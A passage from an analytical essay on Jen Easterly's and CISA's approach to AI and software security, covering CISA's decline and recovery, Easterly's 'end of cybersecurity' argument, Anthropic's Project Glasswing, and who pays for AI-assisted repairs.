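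Swanson recommended a "machine learning bill of materials", which would add models to the list of software components that Easterly favoured. He also wanted enforceable policies, and thought the government should require both makers and buyers of AI to know and manage their risks. His company sold tools for doing this, so it stood to gain from such a rule. His point about inventories is still strong, because a power company can't follow the Guidelines if it doesn't know which models it runs.

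Representative Sheila Jackson Lee of Texas raised liability in a written statement, arguing that the buyer, not the manufacturer, bears the cost when a computer makes an error. With AI, she argued, this would encourage companies to replace people with machines held to a lower standard of care. Neither the Roadmap nor the Guidelines would change who bears that cost.

CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. After President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026, the law firm Alston & Bird told companies to watch for new CISA directives. These do not directly bind AI developers, but they can still affect private companies because the government is a large customer.

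### CISA after Easterly

After these two documents, CISA joined the NSA and allied agencies in publishing *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. It is for organisations that run AI built by someone else, as the power company does. CISA kept publishing AI guidance after Easterly left and Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. *AI Data Security*, from May 2025, covers poisoned data and other risks. In December 2025 CISA and its partners published principles for using AI in the systems that control physical equipment in places such as power stations.

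The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also built on earlier efforts to promote secure-by-design AI, according to CyberScoop. It called for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first such centre for a technology instead of an industry, which suggests the government no longer saw AI as just another kind of software.

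But by May 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Trump's budget for the following year proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more jobs. Einstein had left in 2025 and CISA had not replaced her. CISA was not among the agencies that Anthropic first gave access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. One industry source described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Even before the cuts, some experts had doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure.

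CISA's role in White House policy shrank as well. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse to coordinate the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities. The Treasury only had to consult CISA and other agencies. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

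*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA may have had an unannounced role, but the White House was not presenting it as the agency that infrastructure operators should turn to.

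CISA had begun to reverse the cuts by late November. Sabin (2026) reported in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* that about 400 candidates were going through hiring or security checks and that CISA planned to hire at least 600 more people. The agency still had no confirmed director, and Trump's nominee, the Palantir security executive Mike LoSapio, faced opposition from both parties.

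On 30 November CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents to automate break-ins at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) supports Lai and Spring's view of what to do first, since the agency found that these attackers were faster and reached more targets but used familiar techniques against familiar flaws. Its advice included multifactor authentication and faster patching, so CISA was still asking customers to install patches three years after Easterly said "we can't live in that world with AI".

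## Could AI fix the insecure software she blames for most breaches?

After leaving CISA, Easterly began to argue that AI could end the routine of patching she had complained about since 2023. She made the case most fully in *The End of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, and in talks that autumn. She had raised the possibility of using AI to translate old code into memory-safe languages as early as May 2023, when she was also warning that AI might be the century's most powerful weapon.

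### The argument for an end to cybersecurity

Easterly blamed most intrusions on preventable defects in widely used products, as she had in her Carnegie Mellon speech. The United States "does not have a cybersecurity problem", she wrote. "It has a software quality problem." In 1988 the Morris worm, an experimental program, crippled the early internet by exploiting badly designed software. She wrote that Chinese state hackers were still using the same types of flaw nearly forty years later.

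Easterly says makers leave the defects in for economic reasons. Buyers can't tell whether a product is secure, so makers gain little from protecting it and compete instead on price, launch date and convenience. They are rarely liable when a product fails. Much of the code behind critical infrastructure is also decades old, and rewriting it has been too slow and expensive to make business sense. Customers make up for unsafe products by buying antivirus programs, firewalls and monitoring services, which she calls an "aftermarket."

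AI could cut the cost of fixing insecure software by finding flaws, writing patches and rewriting old programs. If it does, software makers would lose their best excuse for keeping insecure code in use. Attackers would have far fewer ways in, and customers would need to buy far fewer security products to protect the software they use.

Easterly attached conditions to this forecast. According to SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete*, she told a conference held by the software company AuditBoard that AI "will lead to the end of cybersecurity", but only if people build, deploy and govern it securely. In the essay she also called on government, companies and investors to change the economic incentives, and to hurry, because America's adversaries want to use AI for attacks. She thought cybersecurity "as we currently know it" might end, but she did not expect perfect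 safety.

Even if AI makes fixes easier to write, they don't help until somebody installs them. This problem appears in Easterly's own examples. She wrote that the Chinese groups took advantage of "unpatched systems" and poorly secured routers, and the maker of an unpatched system may have published the fix years ago.

### Her position since joining RSAC

Easterly now earns her living from the security industry. The first RSAC conference she led, in San Francisco in March 2026, drew 43,000 people. She said there that AI could end the "soulless cycle of patching and patching", but that this would not end the nearly $250 billion security industry as we know it, according to The Register's *Jen Easterly, cybersecurity's 'relentless optimist'* (2026).

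That message is softer than her essay's title, and her new job gives her a reason to soften it, since RSAC needs security companies and their staff to keep attending. But her forecast hardly changed. She still expected AI to turn ransomware from a huge criminal business into a "shocking anomaly" and to free security workers for harder problems than "compensating for poorly designed software".

Easterly made a bolder claim a few weeks later, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Smith's *Why Public Defense Infrastructure Can't Wait* reported in April 2026 that she called it the beginning of the end of cybersecurity as we know it. In her post on the subject, she said that cybersecurity would continue "as a mission". She also wrote that repairing old code with AI was not enough in the long run, and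 that developers should use AI to write safer software from the start.

### What a perfect rewrite would leave

A hypothetical product with 900 known flaws would have 600 memory errors at the two-thirds share Easterly cited in 2023. If AI translated the whole product into a memory-safe language without a mistake, the other 300 flaws would remain. They might include a web page that shows one customer another customer's records, a flaw that is as easy to write in Rust as in C.

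Removing two-thirds of the flaws may reduce the danger by less than two-thirds, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose each flaw has an independent 1% chance of giving an attacker a way in during a given year. A break-in is then almost certain with 900 flaws, about 95% likely with 300, and about 26% likely with 30. Real flaws are not equally dangerous, and memory errors are often among the worst, so the rewrite would probably do better than this. But the calculation shows why Easterly's forecast depends on AI repairing nearly everything.

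The rewrite would do nothing about a stolen password. In *The Aftermarket She Diagnosed is the Aftermarket She Prescribed*, Paranj objects that many breaches come from how an organisation sets up its systems, such as an account with too much access, a storage folder left open to the public, or a login without multifactor authentication. A model that reads source code will not find these errors, because they aren't in the code. Paranj's example is a law firm that the British data protection regulator fined £60,000 after a ransomware attack. The firm had no firewall or multifactor authentication, and an unused account had stayed active for years.

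This is a good objection to the claim that better code would end most breaches, but it is weaker against Easterly's whole programme, which has always included secure defaults. A product that requires multifactor authentication from the first login prevents one of the law firm's mistakes, and building one doesn't require AI. Paranj also argues that Easterly has a "blind spot" for preventing whole classes of flaw, but Easterly had spent years urging software makers to adopt memory-safe languages, which do that. Paranj more usefully suggests turning each flaw AI finds into an automated check that runs whenever a developer changes the code, so that nobody has to find the same kind of flaw twice.

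Many cybercrimes don't require a flaw in code or settings. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to FBI figures in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Fake investments accounted for more than $8.6 billion, criminals posing as a colleague or business contact for $3 billion, and fake technical support for $2.1 billion. These three kinds of fraud made up about two-thirds of the total, and they work mainly by deceiving people. The figures measure only money lost, so they leave out much of the harm Easterly worries about most, such as a hospital that cannot treat patients or a power cut in wartime. But they show that a country with excellent software would still have a lot of cybercrime.

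Geller (2026) reported in *Don't let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* that, in September 2026, officials and executives were still saying that simple attacks matter far more than anything AI is doing. That fits Easterly's view that attackers mostly use old methods. It also suggests that much of the available improvement would come from dull work that organisations could have done years ago.

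### Can AI be trusted to write the repairs?

AI models learn to program from code that people wrote, including insecure code, and they can reproduce its mistakes. A software maker that uses AI to repair its products might therefore introduce new flaws while fixing old ones.

Software makers don't have to trust an AI to avoid memory errors if it writes in Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, applies the same memory checks whether a person or a model wrote the code. The main loophole is that Rust lets programmers mark a section as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves. A line-by-line translation of a C program may need many such sections and gain little. A good translation has to reorganise the program, which is the expensive work Easterly hopes AI will do.

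A compiler can't check whether the new program does what the old one did. A bank's software may depend on a quirk that nobody has written down, and a rewrite may remove it. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but they can't try every input.

The consultancy Forrester concluded in *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* that AI "cannot yet autonomously remediate legacy software at scale". Models have improved quickly, so judgements about what they cannot do soon become outdated. But Forrester's explanation is partly that most organisations lack the context, confidence or appetite for risk to let AI make large changes unsupervised. Better models will not fix the lack of context if, for example, nobody at a hospital remembers why its scheduling system was built the way it was.

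Flaws are even harder to fix in the equipment Easterly worries about most. Chris Grove of the security company Nozomi Networks told Axios that the devices that run a cargo ship or a cell tower are harder to update than ordinary software. Iran-linked hackers were already attacking such equipment in the water and energy sectors in April 2026, before models like Mythos Preview were widely available.

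### Project Glasswing

The best test of her argument so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing*. The company gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026).

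This supports Easterly's view that important software was full of serious flaws and that AI can find them in large numbers. She wrote in her post that the flaws belonged to "the same categories of flaws we have seen for decades".

The project has shown much less about repair. Anthropic said that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Easterly had similarly said that fixing flaws had always been harder than finding them, because engineers have to understand the cause of a flaw, write a correction, test it and get it into complicated systems without breaking them. She expected AI to speed up each of these steps. If it speeds up finding flaws much more than fixing them, somebody will have to keep a long list of dangerous, unpatched flaws secret.

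Suppose a company's AI finds 50 flaws a week and its engineers can check and fix 20. After ten weeks the company has 300 known flaws waiting, and hiring a few more engineers will not clear them. Removing a whole class of flaws at once, as rewriting code in a memory-safe language does, is then more attractive than it was when flaws were found slowly.

Axios noted that Mythos Preview can also write exploits. Defenders can use a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious and deserves attention first. Attackers would benefit more directly, which is why Anthropic kept the model from the public.

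Access soon spread beyond the early partners. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. CISA, which had no access in April, was using Mythos on government code by July, according to a Reuters report cited in *US National Cybersecurity Agency Using Anthropic's Mythos For Bug Hunting* (Asokan, 2026). Easterly had written in April that the agency could play "a critical coordinating role".

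### The race to patch

Even before Glasswing, some of the industry's best-known figures expected attackers to gain first. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, and Morgan Adamski, a former senior official at US Cyber Command, said that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them, that attackers were building exploits more quickly, and that most organisations were unprepared. The article came out the same week that Easterly described the end of patching at her conference, and both forecasts can be true if the bad years come first.

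In *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, Ellis (2026) explains why attackers might stay ahead for longer. An attacker with a capable model can build and test exploits against tens of thousands of targets without asking permission, while a defender needs a budget, a risk assessment and an approved time to make a change. Ellis describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated a program that depends on it. AI could write the update in an afternoon, but the airport would still have to decide whether it was safe to install.

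Defenders also have advantages: a software maker can search its own source code and design documents, which an attacker often can't see, and a single correction can protect every customer. These advantages are largest before a product goes on sale, when the maker can fix a flaw without waiting for customers to install a patch. That is a good reason to take Easterly's long-term goal more seriously than the clean-up of old code.

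Two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, showed in October 2026 that attackers can act before most defenders know there is a problem. Ezra and Zhang (2026) report in *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* that word of the flaws leaked before the fix was out, and that attempts to exploit them began four days before the public disclosure.

The fix then had to reach websites through the cycle of patching that Easterly wants to end. AI that writes patches faster might have shortened the period of danger, but only software without the flaws would have prevented it. Ezra and Zhang, writing for the investment firm a16z, argue that more intensive patching won't close the gap and that organisations need products that protect systems nobody can patch quickly. The firm has a financial interest in this view because it invests in new security companies. If they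 are right, AI will expand the aftermarket for security products for some years before shrinking it.

An untested patch installed in a hurry can break the system it is meant to protect, and a small water company has few people to test patches.

Time may be short. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has models with such abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Easterly's warning that the window was closing looks sound. But she underestimated, at least in the opening argument of her essay, how much of the work would fall to people who test and install repairs.

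### Who pays for the repairs?

AI makes software cheaper to repair, but a maker that can leave the losses to its customers may still not repair it. Suppose that fixing a product properly costs $10 million, and that its flaws cost customers $20 million a year but the maker only $1 million a year in lost sales. A maker that looks only one year ahead won't fix the product, even if AI cuts the cost of the repair to $2 million. If a new law also makes the maker bear $5 million a year of its customers' losses, it will pay $2 million for the repair, though it would not have paid $10 million. In this invented example, the maker fixes the product only when the repair is cheaper and the law has changed, so Easterly is right to make changed incentives a condition.

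Companies and policymakers once pushed Microsoft into a security overhaul in which 8,500 employees stopped developing new Windows features for two months while engineers retrained the staff, according to a history in Lawfare. That is about 1,400 person-years of work, more than most software makers could spare. AI might make such an overhaul feasible for smaller companies, but Microsoft acted because customers and officials demanded it.

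Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organisations use AI to find and patch flaws in the products they run, without waiting for the vendor. This would help a hospital whose supplier is slow or has gone out of business. But the hospital would be paying to repair a product it had already bought, and would be responsible if the repair went wrong. Easterly has objected to that arrangement since her Carnegie Mellon speech, and good AI tools could help vendors justify it.

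Easterly still wanted a software liability law when she spoke to Just Security in June 2025. She also welcomed the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU, and considered it close to CISA's principles. She compared it to the EU's privacy law, which many American companies have to follow because they do business in Europe. Without an American liability law, the European act may have more influence than Congress on whether software makers spend their savings from AI on making software safer.
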